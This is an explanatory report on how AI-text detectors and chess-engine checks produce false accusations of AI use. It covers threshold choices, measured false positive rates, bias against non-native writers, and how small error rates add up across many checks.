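# False accusations of AI use: base rates, multiple testing and the limits of statistical evidence

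## From a score to an accusation: the steps and the terms

An AI detector is a program that scores how closely a text resembles text written by a language model such as ChatGPT. Schools and universities run detectors on student work, and some publishers and scientific conferences run them on manuscripts and reviews, to find people who used AI where the rules forbid it. Chess officials look for players who break the rules by secretly consulting a chess engine, a program that finds stronger moves than any human can. Chess has the longest experience of using statistics to look for forbidden AI use. In this report, "AI use" covers help from both language models and chess engines.

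All of these tests are sometimes wrong. A false accusation of AI use is an accusation against a person who did not break the rule. The number of false accusations depends on the quality of the test, how many people an institution checks, how common the offence is among them, and how a suspect came to its notice. A detector that wrongly flags one innocent essay in a hundred seems safe to a teacher checking a single essay, but a university that checks 50,000 innocent essays a year should expect it to wrongly flag about 500.

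### From upload to finding

In *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes a case that went through every stage. An international student submitted a module assignment, and the university ran it through software from Turnitin, which sells text-matching and AI detection to schools and universities. The software reported a high percentage of AI-generated content.

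Turnitin describes how the October 2026 version of its software scores English texts; the student's assignment went through an earlier version. The software drops lists, headers, references and tables, and does not process a document with fewer than 300 words of prose left. It gives each remaining sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding sentences into account. Sentences above a threshold set by Turnitin are labelled "AI", and the document's score is the percentage of sentences with that label. If the percentage is between 1 and 19, Turnitin shows the teacher only an asterisk because, as it explains in *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report*, its tests found more false positives in that range.

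A score becomes a flag when it reaches a threshold, which the institution can influence. The University of Melbourne's staff guidance, *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, suggests looking at results of 20% or more. *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), from Pangram, another detection company, treats scores above 60% as a reason to talk to the writer, but recommends that a school with a total ban on AI look into even a 15% score, which is too low for Turnitin to display.

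The number of papers flagged depends heavily on the threshold. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reports that Turnitin's detector checked more than 65 million papers in its first months. About 10.3% of them scored at least 20%, and 3.3% scored at least 80%. A threshold of 20% would therefore flag more than six million papers, and a threshold of 80% a little over two million.

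When a detector returns labels, the threshold is the choice of which labels count as a flag. GPTZero sorts texts into "AI", "Mixed" and "Human" and attaches a level of confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tried several definitions of a flag on the same essays. When it counted "Mixed" results as AI use and also accepted lower confidence, the share of human essays flagged rose about tenfold. Researchers can also choose an acceptable error rate first and set the threshold to match it. *IdeaLens* (2026) set the threshold for its own detectors so that 1% of 80,000 human documents would be wrongly flagged as AI. It also used Pangram 4, which reports what fractions of a text it classes as AI-written, AI-assisted and human. It counted a text as AI when the AI-written fraction plus half the AI-assisted fraction was at least 0.5, so a text that was 30% AI-written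 and 40% AI-assisted would just qualify.

At this point the work has been flagged, but nobody has accused the student. A person, usually the teacher or an academic integrity officer, decides what to do next. Melbourne does not let its staff allege misconduct on a high score alone. They must first find other evidence, such as invented references or writing quite unlike the student's earlier work, and they may speak to the student while they look. Under the OIA's *Casework note*, a university that makes an accusation should put it in writing, with its reasons and all the evidence, including the detector's report. In the 2025 case, the university called the student to a viva, an oral examination about the submitted work, and convened a misconduct panel after finding the answers unsatisfactory.

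At the hearing, the university has to prove its case, usually on the balance of probabilities, which means the panel must think misconduct more likely than not. The University of Adelaide's *Determining The Outcome* sets that standard for the university's decision-makers and gives a Turnitin report as an example of evidence that is hard to dispute because it is automated and impartial. That seems fair for Turnitin's older text-matching report, where anyone can compare the copied passage with its source, but it fits an AI score badly. As *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, an AI detector has no source to cite, so nobody can check its output in that way. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) imagines a professor who accuses a student because of a "95% AI" score and then cannot explain the number at the hearing. Turnitin concedes that its own detector's individual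 predictions may not always be explainable in simple terms.

The panel found that the student had used unacknowledged AI material and colluded with another person. The student had to retake the module and write a reflective essay, and was told to expect a degree mark 10% lower. The university dismissed an appeal. The ombudsman, the OIA, then accepted the collusion finding but not the AI finding, because the university had not shown what evidence the panel had based it on. The university said the student had admitted in the viva to translating and paraphrasing with AI, but in the transcript the student mentioned only using Google to find synonyms. No one had considered the student's notes and drafts, although the university's own procedures required it, or whether the detector might be less reliable for a non-native writer of English. The OIA recommended that the university start afresh, and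 did not decide whether the student had used AI.

### What a detector's percentage means

Modern detectors learn from examples. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, trained to tell human text from AI text. The training set contains human texts and "synthetic mirrors", which a language model wrote to match them. Training adjusts the settings until human examples tend to get low scores and AI examples high ones. For a later version, Pangram added human-written texts that AI had edited, using 303 instructions such as "Make this more descriptive". Given a new essay, the network returns a score for how closely it resembles the human or the AI examples, but it has no information about who wrote it.

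In *Who Wrote This?*, the mathematical scientist Schnell (2026) considers what an instructor should make of the result "98% AI-generated". The percentage sign alone doesn't show what the number measures. Most people would read it as a 98% probability that the essay came from an AI, but Schnell notes that it could also be the fraction of sentences that look AI-written, a percentile within some reference collection, a measure of similarity, or a raw model score rescaled to look like a probability.

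The companies explain their scores, but the scores measure different things. Turnitin's 98% means that 98 of every hundred sentences it evaluated were over the threshold. Pangram's guide also describes a share of the text, so 30% on a ten-page paper means roughly three pages. GPTZero reports the model's confidence in its classification of the whole document, and warns that "100% AI" does not mean that every sentence came from an AI. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) describes another score, for software developers who use that model. It measures the degree of AI assistance from 0 to 1, with "lightly AI-assisted" starting above 0.25 and "AI" at 0.75. A 0.5 on that scale does not mean that half the text came from an AI, or that there is a 50% chance that an AI wrote it.

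The most common mistake is probably to read the share of a text flagged as AI-written as the probability that AI was used. Even a high share can be wrong, because a person with a very regular style could write an essay in which nearly every sentence scores above the threshold. Short texts make this worse, because Turnitin says its result for documents of a few hundred words is mostly all or nothing, so an essay with some AI text can be reported as entirely AI-written.

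Even a score that really is a confidence needs careful interpretation. *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, a post by Adam on GPTZero's site, explains that a detector should ideally be right 79% of the time among documents that score around 79%, a property statisticians call calibration. Adam adds that perfect calibration is nearly impossible. Schnell objects that even a well-calibrated score is calibrated on a particular collection of texts. If half of that collection was AI-written, the score may not hold in a class where hardly anyone uses AI. GPTZero's promised error rate of below 2% for "highly confident" results has the same limit, because it is an average over texts that may look nothing like those from a particular class.

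### AI use and forbidden AI use

Even if a detector is right that an AI produced some of the words, the student may not have broken any rule. Schnell describes one writer who drafts an essay alone and has an AI correct the grammar, another who takes an outline from an AI and writes every sentence, and a third who supplies the argument, gets an AI draft and then rebuilds each paragraph. One university might allow all three and another none. Conversely, a student who takes forbidden help with ideas but writes the prose unaided may leave nothing for a detector to find.

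Schnell divides the reasoning behind an accusation into four steps: a text resembles AI writing, an AI was its source, a particular person did a particular thing, and in doing so that person broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence, and a detector can help with the first two at most.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on academic prose and on AI rewrites of it, and found that permitted kinds of editing could trigger flags. It also found that a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to evade detection, reduced the detection of AI-labelled text to below 4%. The study is limited because the researchers did not know whether the recent originals were free of AI and did not verify that the light edits were only grammatical. Turnitin reports that ordinary spelling and grammar corrections from the writing tool Grammarly mostly did not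 set off its detector, but that text from Grammarly's generative features probably will. Because both come from the same product, a student could be flagged for using a generative feature that they may not have noticed was different from a grammar correction.

Chess is simpler in this respect, because no player may consult an engine during an ordinary tournament game.

### Four outcomes and three questions

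A case is guilty if the person used AI against the rules, and innocent otherwise. The detector either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. Schnell has an example with 10,000 essays, of which 1% are AI-generated, and a detector that classifies 95% of each kind correctly. If the rules ban all AI use, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilty** | 95 (correct flags) | 5 (missed) | 100 |
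| **Innocent** | 495 (false flags) | 9,405 (correctly passed) | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Three quantities describe the table:

- The **false positive rate**, written α, is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags: 495 of 9,900, or 5%.
- The **detection rate**, written β, is the share of guilty cases that it flags: 95 of 100, or 95%.
- The **base rate**, written π, is the share of all checked cases that are guilty, before anyone looks at a test result: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

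A real university sees only the bottom row. It knows that it has 590 flags, and not which of them are the 95.

The value of α depends on who counts as innocent. Turnitin defines its false positive rate as the share of fully human-written documents that its software flags. This excludes essays that students polished with AI with permission, even though those students broke no rule. Where a university allows some AI use, the false positive rate among students who followed the rules can therefore be higher than the rate Turnitin measured.

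People often confuse three questions about such a test. The first is how often the detector flags an innocent text, which is 5% of the time in the example. The second is how likely the detector is to flag at least one innocent student when the university checks a whole batch. With 100 innocent students and independent errors, that probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The third, which a panel has to answer, is how likely a flagged text is to be innocent. Here that is 495 out of 590, or 84%. Somebody who hears "5% false positives" and concludes that a flagged student is 95% certain to be guilty has used the answer to the first question to answer the third. The next three sections take the questions in this order.

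A report on a test can keep its error rates separate from the probability that a flagged submission was copied. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) designed exercises on which AI assistants tend to give telltale answers. It estimated that its test would flag at least 95% of students who copied blindly from the assistants it was built for, and fewer than 8 in 10,000 genuine students. It separately reported that if 1% of students copy, a flagged submission has at least a 93.0% probability of being copied, which is the figure a panel needs. But the estimates for genuine students came from educators' judgements of how those students would answer. Under a more cautious assumption, the upper limit on false flags rose to about 1 in 50, and the minimum probability of copying fell from 93.0% to 31.7%.

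## How false positive rates are measured, and what has been found

Researchers measure a detector's false positive rate by running it on human-written texts and calculating the share it flags. They usually use texts written before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Language models existed before then, but so few people wrote with them that an essay or article with a reliable earlier date is almost certainly human work.

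The hard part of measuring a false positive rate is choosing texts known to be human-written. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some researchers probably used AI to write the newer abstracts, so those percentages mix correct flags with false ones.

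Many old texts also come from public collections that a detector's developers may have used for training, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. Some contain machine-generated text despite their early dates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, assembled 9,687 English documents whose human authorship they trusted. They left out web snippets from before 2022 to which somebody had later added AI-written summaries, and everything not in English, because they suspected machine translation. This made the set cleaner but less representative of what a university receives, since some students put drafts through translation software.

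### What a clean result can show

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the web pages that AI search engines cite, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from before 2022. Neither detector flagged any of them, so the study reports a false positive rate of zero. The true rate could still be well above zero, because 200 texts may have been too few to produce an error.

If a detector's true false positive rate is p and its errors on different texts are independent, the probability of no false flags in n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1.5%, a detector would produce no false flags in 200 texts about 5% of the time. Any higher rate would make that result less likely, so 1.5% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule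 of three. To show that a detector wrongly flags no more than 1 text in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 control texts with no flags. The 3 becomes 4.7 if one text is flagged and 6.3 if two are.

The independence assumption can matter a lot. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% on each one's false positive rate. But only 99 authors wrote the passages, five each. If false flags come mostly from a writer's style, five passages by the same person provide little more information than one. In the extreme case, the effective sample size is 99 and the limit rises to 3%.

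### Stated and measured rates

*Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, by Turnitin's chief product officer, Chechitelli, gives a false positive rate of less than 1% "for documents with 20% or more AI writing" and about 4% for single sentences. The first figure means that fewer than 1 in 100 fully human-written documents score 20% or more. It does not measure what share of the documents with such scores are human-written.

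Turnitin's figure also leaves out short texts and low scores. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reports that the company raised its minimum length from 150 to 300 words because the detector was more accurate on longer submissions. At the same time, Turnitin began marking scores under 20% with an asterisk. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide says the current display, which shows an asterisk and no highlighted text for these scores, dates from July 8, 2024.

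Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* states a false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays, or 1 in 25,000. By the rule of three, establishing a rate that low would take about 75,000 human-written essays with no flags. Pangram also quotes a rate of 0.51% from a Turnitin white paper, but this is a competitor's account of Turnitin's result. GPTZero claims a rate of less than 1% on its own benchmark, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*.

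In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025), who declared no financial interest in the outcome, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages written before 2020. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the passages, Originality.ai 0.1% and GPTZero 0.7%. An older open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa flagged 95%, too many for it to be useful. The three commercial detectors did well on this sample, but it included no student essays. About half of the passages were excerpts from novels published before 2000, and the rest were news, blogs, résumés and reviews.

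*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, by Isley, Gaebler and Goel, comes much closer to what a university would check. Its control texts are essays of roughly 250 to 500 words that people submitted to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2022. The share of essays flagged depended on which labels counted:

| What counted as a flag | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
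| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", high confidence | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release. The researchers reasonably assume that nobody used it in time, but most of the rates are highest that year, so a few of the flags may be correct. Rounding hides Pangram's strict rate, but the study's figures for applicants, who each submitted several essays, imply roughly one flag in 1,500 essays. That is low, but far above 1 in 25,000. Pangram has since released newer versions.

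Two larger tests used those newer versions. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of their 9,687 documents while catching about 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose language model from Google that was prompted to say who wrote the text, flagged one document and caught as many AI texts. The researchers point out that there were too few errors to tell which of the two is better. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from 2019 to 2021. It flagged two, even with "mixed" results counted as flags.

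The table shows how high the true rate could be after each of these nearly clean runs, if errors are independent.

| Test | Control texts | Detector | Flags | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts, several genres | Pangram, GPTZero | 0 each | 1.5% |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | 306 abstracts | Pangram, GPTZero | 0 each | 1.0% |
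| Epoch AI | 495 passages | Pangram, GPTZero | 0 each | 0.6% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | Pangram | 0 | 0.15% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 documents | Pangram | 0 | 0.03% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 20,100 web pages | Pangram | 2 | 0.03% |

So the best current detector probably flags fewer than 1 in 3,000 human texts of the kinds in the two largest tests. None of the tests included enough texts to confirm a rate as low as 1 in 25,000. They also don't measure the false positive rate of Turnitin, the detector in the student's case described earlier.

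### Why the rate changes from one set of texts to another

Visokay and colleagues also tested a small open model from Pangram. They set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark collection. At the same threshold, it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages from that period that mixed English with another language. The commercial Pangram 4 did not have this problem, but the result shows that a threshold tuned on one collection may not give the same false positive rate on another.

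A small difference between collections of human text can multiply the false positive rate, because a threshold set at 1% lies in the tail of the human scores. If scores followed a bell curve, raising all of them by about 0.6 standard deviations would increase the share above the threshold from 1% to 4.5%. The open model's false flags tended to cluster on particular websites, and the researchers suspect that it was reacting more to page templates than to what people had written.

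Genre affects commercial detectors too. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.1% of the passages that Jabarian and Imas collected, but 19 of the 495 (3.8%) in the Epoch AI test. Sixteen of those 19 were fiction, nearly 10% of the fiction passages in the test. Jabarian and Imas used old novels, while Epoch AI used published short fiction, and the detector may have changed between the tests. A school that relied on the 0.1% figure for a creative writing course could badly underestimate how often the detector would wrongly flag students' work.

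Short texts contain less evidence for a detector to use, so one formulaic phrase can strongly affect the result. Jabarian and Imas found that on restaurant review passages under 50 words, the false positive rate reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero. Both detectors had much lower rates on the collection as a whole.

The false positive rate also depends, for a similar reason, on which labels count as positive. A document gets the label "AI" only if most of it looks AI-written, but one passage that does can be enough for "Mixed", so human writing is more likely to be labeled "Mixed" by mistake. This is probably why Pangram's false positive rate on the admissions essays rose from at most 0.1% to as much as 2.8% when "Mixed" counted.

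Extra text and formatting in an essay file can also change the detector's result. Isley, Gaebler and Goel removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting from their files before the final run. This changed the label on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the model card for Pangram 4.1, a document describing the detector's limits, lists reference sections and AI translations as out of scope and PDF text extraction as a possible source of errors. A teacher who uploads a PDF with its bibliography may be relying on an error rate that nobody measured for such files.

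AI editing causes the largest increase in flags. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to polish its human-written abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished 2013–2015 abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. For the 2023–2025 abstracts, the figures were 80% and 49%. The model was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond fixing grammar, and the detectors were arguably right to detect AI use. But at a university that allows such polishing, all these flags would count as false positives.

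The same study found that Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. It flagged no theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so the gap may exist because theologians used AI more often, or in ways that are easier to detect, rather than because the detector is biased against the humanities.

### Writers of English as a second language

In the best-known study of false positives, from 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test for people who want to study abroad. Schnell reports that the detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

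The cause seems to have been perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. AI text tends to have low perplexity because language models tend to produce likely words, and several early detectors relied on perplexity directly or indirectly. But people with a limited English vocabulary also use likely words. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average share flagged as AI-written fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now edited the essays.

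This is strong evidence about the detectors of early 2023, but it doesn't show how a detector trained in 2026 will perform, and Schnell cautions against assuming that it does. He also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, and found no disadvantage for non-native writers.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, provide far more data. They tested 13 open detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the three works. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector that ranks how predictable each word is. The detectors were tested on the same manuscripts, so the writers alone can't explain this spread. Park and colleagues used the detectors' default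 settings, which can work very badly. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, reproduce figures showing that GLTR, another of the 13, flagged 99.3% of a general collection of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95.

Park and colleagues had no native writers for comparison, but they compared each manuscript with a version that a human editor had corrected, which changed the style but not the author or content. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while MAGE's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. Different detectors therefore seem to misjudge different kinds of writing, so which writers are wrongly flagged depends on the detector. If detectors simply penalized non-native English, editing should have lowered the rate for all of them. None of the 13 detectors tested was a commercial product of the kind that universities buy.

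Li and Wan tested open detectors on 5,138 short essays by 2,569 people, nearly all learners of English in Asia, and on AI versions of the same essays. The writer's level of English and language environment affected accuracy for almost every detector. Accuracy reflects both false flags and missed AI texts, so this does not show that weaker writers face more false accusations.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel tested GPTZero, a commercial detector, on real applications and found no evidence that international applicants, or those who took an English test, had a higher false positive rate. This is the most relevant of these findings, and it is reassuring, but it rests on few cases. I estimate from the study's standard errors that roughly 4,000 people applied in the three cycles before ChatGPT, and GPTZero flagged about 0.8% of them, or about thirty people. With so few flagged, the study could easily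 miss a rate twice as high in one group. These were also applicants to a competitive graduate program, whose English was probably better than that of many first-year students. For such applicants, the finding rules out a false positive rate anywhere near the 61.3% reported in 2023, but a smaller gap between groups is still possible.

### The argument that some false flags are unavoidable

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) argues that engineering cannot eliminate false positives, because if some students naturally write very much like an AI, a detector that catches AI text must flag their writing too.

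The argument treats each student as a source that produces some texts more often than others, and the AI as another such source. The total variation distance between two sources, written δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. The texts that a detector flags are one such set. So if the detector flags AI text at a rate β, it must flag a student within distance δ of the AI at a rate of at least β − δ. Now let w be the share of students who are that close. Even if the detector never flags anybody else, its average false positive rate α satisfies

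α ≥ w × (β − δ).

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of AI output, and the detector catches 80% of AI texts. The false positive rate across all students, α, is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%, or at least 750 false flags among 10,000 innocent students. If a university instead requires a false positive rate of at most 1% for every individual student, and the student whose writing is closest to the AI's is at a distance of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI texts.

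The mathematics is correct, but whether it describes any real university depends on w. Garland says that nobody has measured w or δ, and that he chose the example to reproduce the high error rates reported in earlier studies. He argues that a w of 5% to 20% is plausible at a diverse university, mainly because international students make up 20–33% of enrolments there and because of the 61.3% that Liang and colleagues found.

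That inference is weak because the inequality concerns the best possible detector. The 2023 detectors confused those essays with AI text, but a better detector may be able to tell them apart. Garland himself warns elsewhere in the paper that a classifier's failure to separate two groups of texts does not prove that they are close. He also cites estimates of the distance between human writing as a whole and AI output. But pooled human writing can be close to AI output even if every individual writer is far from it, because different people can each resemble a different part of what the AI produces.

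We can test the premise by rearranging the inequality as w ≤ α / (β − δ). If a detector catches 80% of AI texts, as in Garland's example, and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, then at most 1.3% of writers can be within 0.05 of the AI. For Pangram 4.1 in the test by Desai and colleagues, α is at most 0.03% and β is about 97%, so w is at most about 0.03%, or one writer in 3,000. That is about 1/300 of the 10% in the example.

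False flags on web pages also seem to depend much more on the detector than on the writing. If some human writing were indistinguishable from AI text, different detectors should tend to falsely flag the same pages. Visokay and colleagues compared the open Pangram model with Binoculars, which uses perplexity, on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected by chance.

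These low rates do not refute Garland's argument, because the control texts are not a sample of any university's students. In a course where everybody summarizes the same article in 500 words, the students' writing could be more similar to AI writing. AI writing can also become more like human writing. When Epoch AI gave language models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, Pangram missed 10% of the results, and 48% of the scientific passages written by Gemini. When human and AI writing overlap, a developer has to choose between missing more AI texts and flagging more humans. At their default settings, most of the errors Pangram and GPTZero make are missed AI texts.

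An average false positive rate can also hide writers who are flagged much more often than others. If one writer in 3,000 writes very much like the AI, a university with 30,000 students has about ten such people, and the detector may flag each of them repeatedly. Tests that use only one text from each writer can't identify them.

Garland recommends that universities measure false positive rates separately for different groups of students, using submissions they already have from before ChatGPT as control texts. By the rule of three, it takes 300 essays without a flag to show that the rate for a group is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A university may not have 3,000 old essays from a small group, such as the speakers of one language.

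## How small error rates add up over many checks

The false positive rate, α, is the probability that a detector wrongly flags a single human-written text. A university checks tens of thousands of texts a year, and a student may hand in forty before graduating, so for both the risk of at least one false flag is higher than α. The size of the increase depends on the number of checks and on whether the detector repeatedly flags the same people.

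### False flags across a university

If a university checks N innocent texts and the detector flags each with probability α, every text adds α to the average number of false flags. The expected total is therefore

N × α.

This holds even if the errors are not independent, because averages add up whether or not the errors are related.

Vanderbilt University submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. The university's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) estimates that the detector, had it been available then, could have wrongly labeled around 750 of them as AI-written. The estimate uses the 1% false positive rate that Turnitin claimed when it launched the detector in April 2023.

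The calculation assumes that people wrote all 75,000 papers themselves. For 2022 that is nearly true, since ChatGPT appeared only on November 30. For a later year, the university would have to leave out the AI-written papers, but this makes little difference. If AI wrote 10% of the papers, the expected number of false positives would fall from 750 to 675.

The other assumption, that Turnitin's 1% rate held at Vanderbilt, matters more. In an update three months before Vanderbilt's decision, Turnitin (2023) supported its figure with a test of 800,000 academic texts from before ChatGPT, but conceded that results in real-world use differed from those in its laboratory. The figure also left out documents with low scores, while Vanderbilt counted any paper labeled as having "some" AI writing. So the true number could have been higher or lower than 750. It would be about 380 at 0.51%, the rate Pangram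 attributes to a later Turnitin white paper, and 3 at the 0.004% Pangram claims for its own detector.

The probability of at least one false flag in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate. If the detector's errors are independent, it passes all N innocent texts with probability (1 − α)ᴺ, so the family-wise error rate is 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, uses the same formula for systems that screen whole populations for suspects, and notes that for small α it is close to 1 − e^(−Nα). With 750 expected false flags, at least one is practically certain, and with 3 expected, the probability is still 95%. Any large university that checks everything should therefore assume that it will flag some innocent students, and the expected number of false flags is more useful to it than the probability of at least one.

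Northern Illinois University calculates that if 2.235 million first-year students in the United States each wrote ten essays, detectors with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 223,500 essays, "assuming all were written by humans". The university calls this a lot of false accusations, but a flag becomes an accusation only if somebody acts on it.

By 2026, an estimate of false flags could no longer assume that students wrote every paper themselves. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that 19.4% of the 33 million submissions the company checked from American higher education between October 2025 and April 2026 scored above 80%. Some of those students had permission to use AI, and others who used it will have scored lower, so 19.4% is not the share of papers that broke the rules. But if we treat the other 26.6 million submissions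 as human-written, a false positive rate of just 0.1% would produce about 26,600 false flags in seven months.

### Forty essays by one honest student

For an honest student, the important number is the probability of getting a false flag at some point. By the same reasoning, if the detector's errors on the student's n essays are independent, that probability is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

At ten essays a year, a student submits 40 over a four-year degree.

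| False positive rate | At least one false flag in 10 essays | At least one in 40 | At least two in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 33% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 0.08% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.001% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, a third of honest students would get a false flag before they graduate. About 6% would get at least two, or some 300 people in a class of 5,000. A teacher who dismisses one flag as bad luck but treats a second as proof could therefore accuse honest students.

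In the middle and bottom rows, the risk is nearly proportional to the number of essays, because the same student is so rarely falsely flagged twice that the risks from each essay nearly add up. At a false-flag rate of 0.01%, the risk over forty essays is close to forty times the risk for one.

The row that applies depends on the detector and the kind of writing. Northern Illinois University cites a Bloomberg test in which the detectors GPTZero and Copyleaks wrongly flagged 1–2% of 500 essays that predated generative AI. At 2%, the risk of at least one false flag over 40 essays is 55%. In *Pangram 3.1*, Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) report a much lower rate of 0.03% for their own company's detector on nearly 63,000 pieces of English academic writing, which gives a risk of 1.2% over 40 essays. But they also report a rate of 3.5% on poetry, which would give a student who submitted ten poems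 a 30% chance of at least one false flag.

### When errors fall on the same writers

The formula for one student assumes that each essay is an independent check with the same false positive rate, α, regardless of who wrote it. But α is an average over students, and Garland gives each student a separate false positive rate.

Suppose that 10,000 honest students submit 40 essays each, and that the average false-flag rate is 1%. The expected number of false flags is 4,000, however the risk is distributed. If every student has the same 1% rate, about 3,300 students get at least one false flag. If 500 students have a rate of 20% and the others have a rate of zero, nearly all of the 500 get at least one, and they average eight each. The university would record about the same total in both cases, but in the second a small group of students would face repeated accusations.

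Clustering of this kind means fewer people are affected than the formula predicts. Positive dependence between people also makes at least one false flag less likely than the formula predicts, provided each person's own rate stays fixed. In the extreme case, where a detector flags either everybody or nobody, the probability of at least one false flag is only α. Pollanen writes that positive dependence would instead raise this probability above the formula's result. That would be right if whatever links the people also raised their individual rates, as a large gathering might in a system that tracks locations.

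In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel report the share of essays a detector flagged and the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay. Each applicant submitted about five essays. For the three cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, if the detector's errors were independent, the share of applicants flagged would be about 1 − (1 − α)⁵, where α is the share of essays flagged. The further the actual share falls below this, the more the errors cluster in the same applicants' essays.

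| What counted as a flag | Year | Essays flagged | Applicants flagged, if errors were independent | Applicants flagged, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram "AI" or "Mixed" | 2020 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| | 2021 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| | 2022 | 2.8% | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 2020 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| | 2021 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| | 2022 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 6.8% |

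The observed figures are all slightly below the predictions. If Pangram's errors in 2022 had all come from a few writers whose every essay it flagged, only 2.8% of applicants would have had a flag. The actual figure, 11.9%, is much closer to what independent errors would produce, so most of these false flags seem to have depended on the particular essay rather than the writer.

But the small gap is some evidence of clustering. In 2022, Pangram flagged 2.8% of essays. At five essays each, that is 14 flags for every 100 applicants, and those flags fell on 11.9 people. So 2.1 of the 14 were second or later flags for the same person, compared with 0.8 if the errors had been independent. The published percentages are rounded, and 2.8% could be anything from 2.75% to 2.85%, but repeat flags would still be at least twice as common as predicted. These are small numbers, since the study's standard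 errors suggest roughly 900 applicants that year, or about 20 repeat flags where independent errors would have produced about 7. The excess could come from writing style, from formatting that appeared in all of one person's files, or from a few applicants who did use ChatGPT on the last day.

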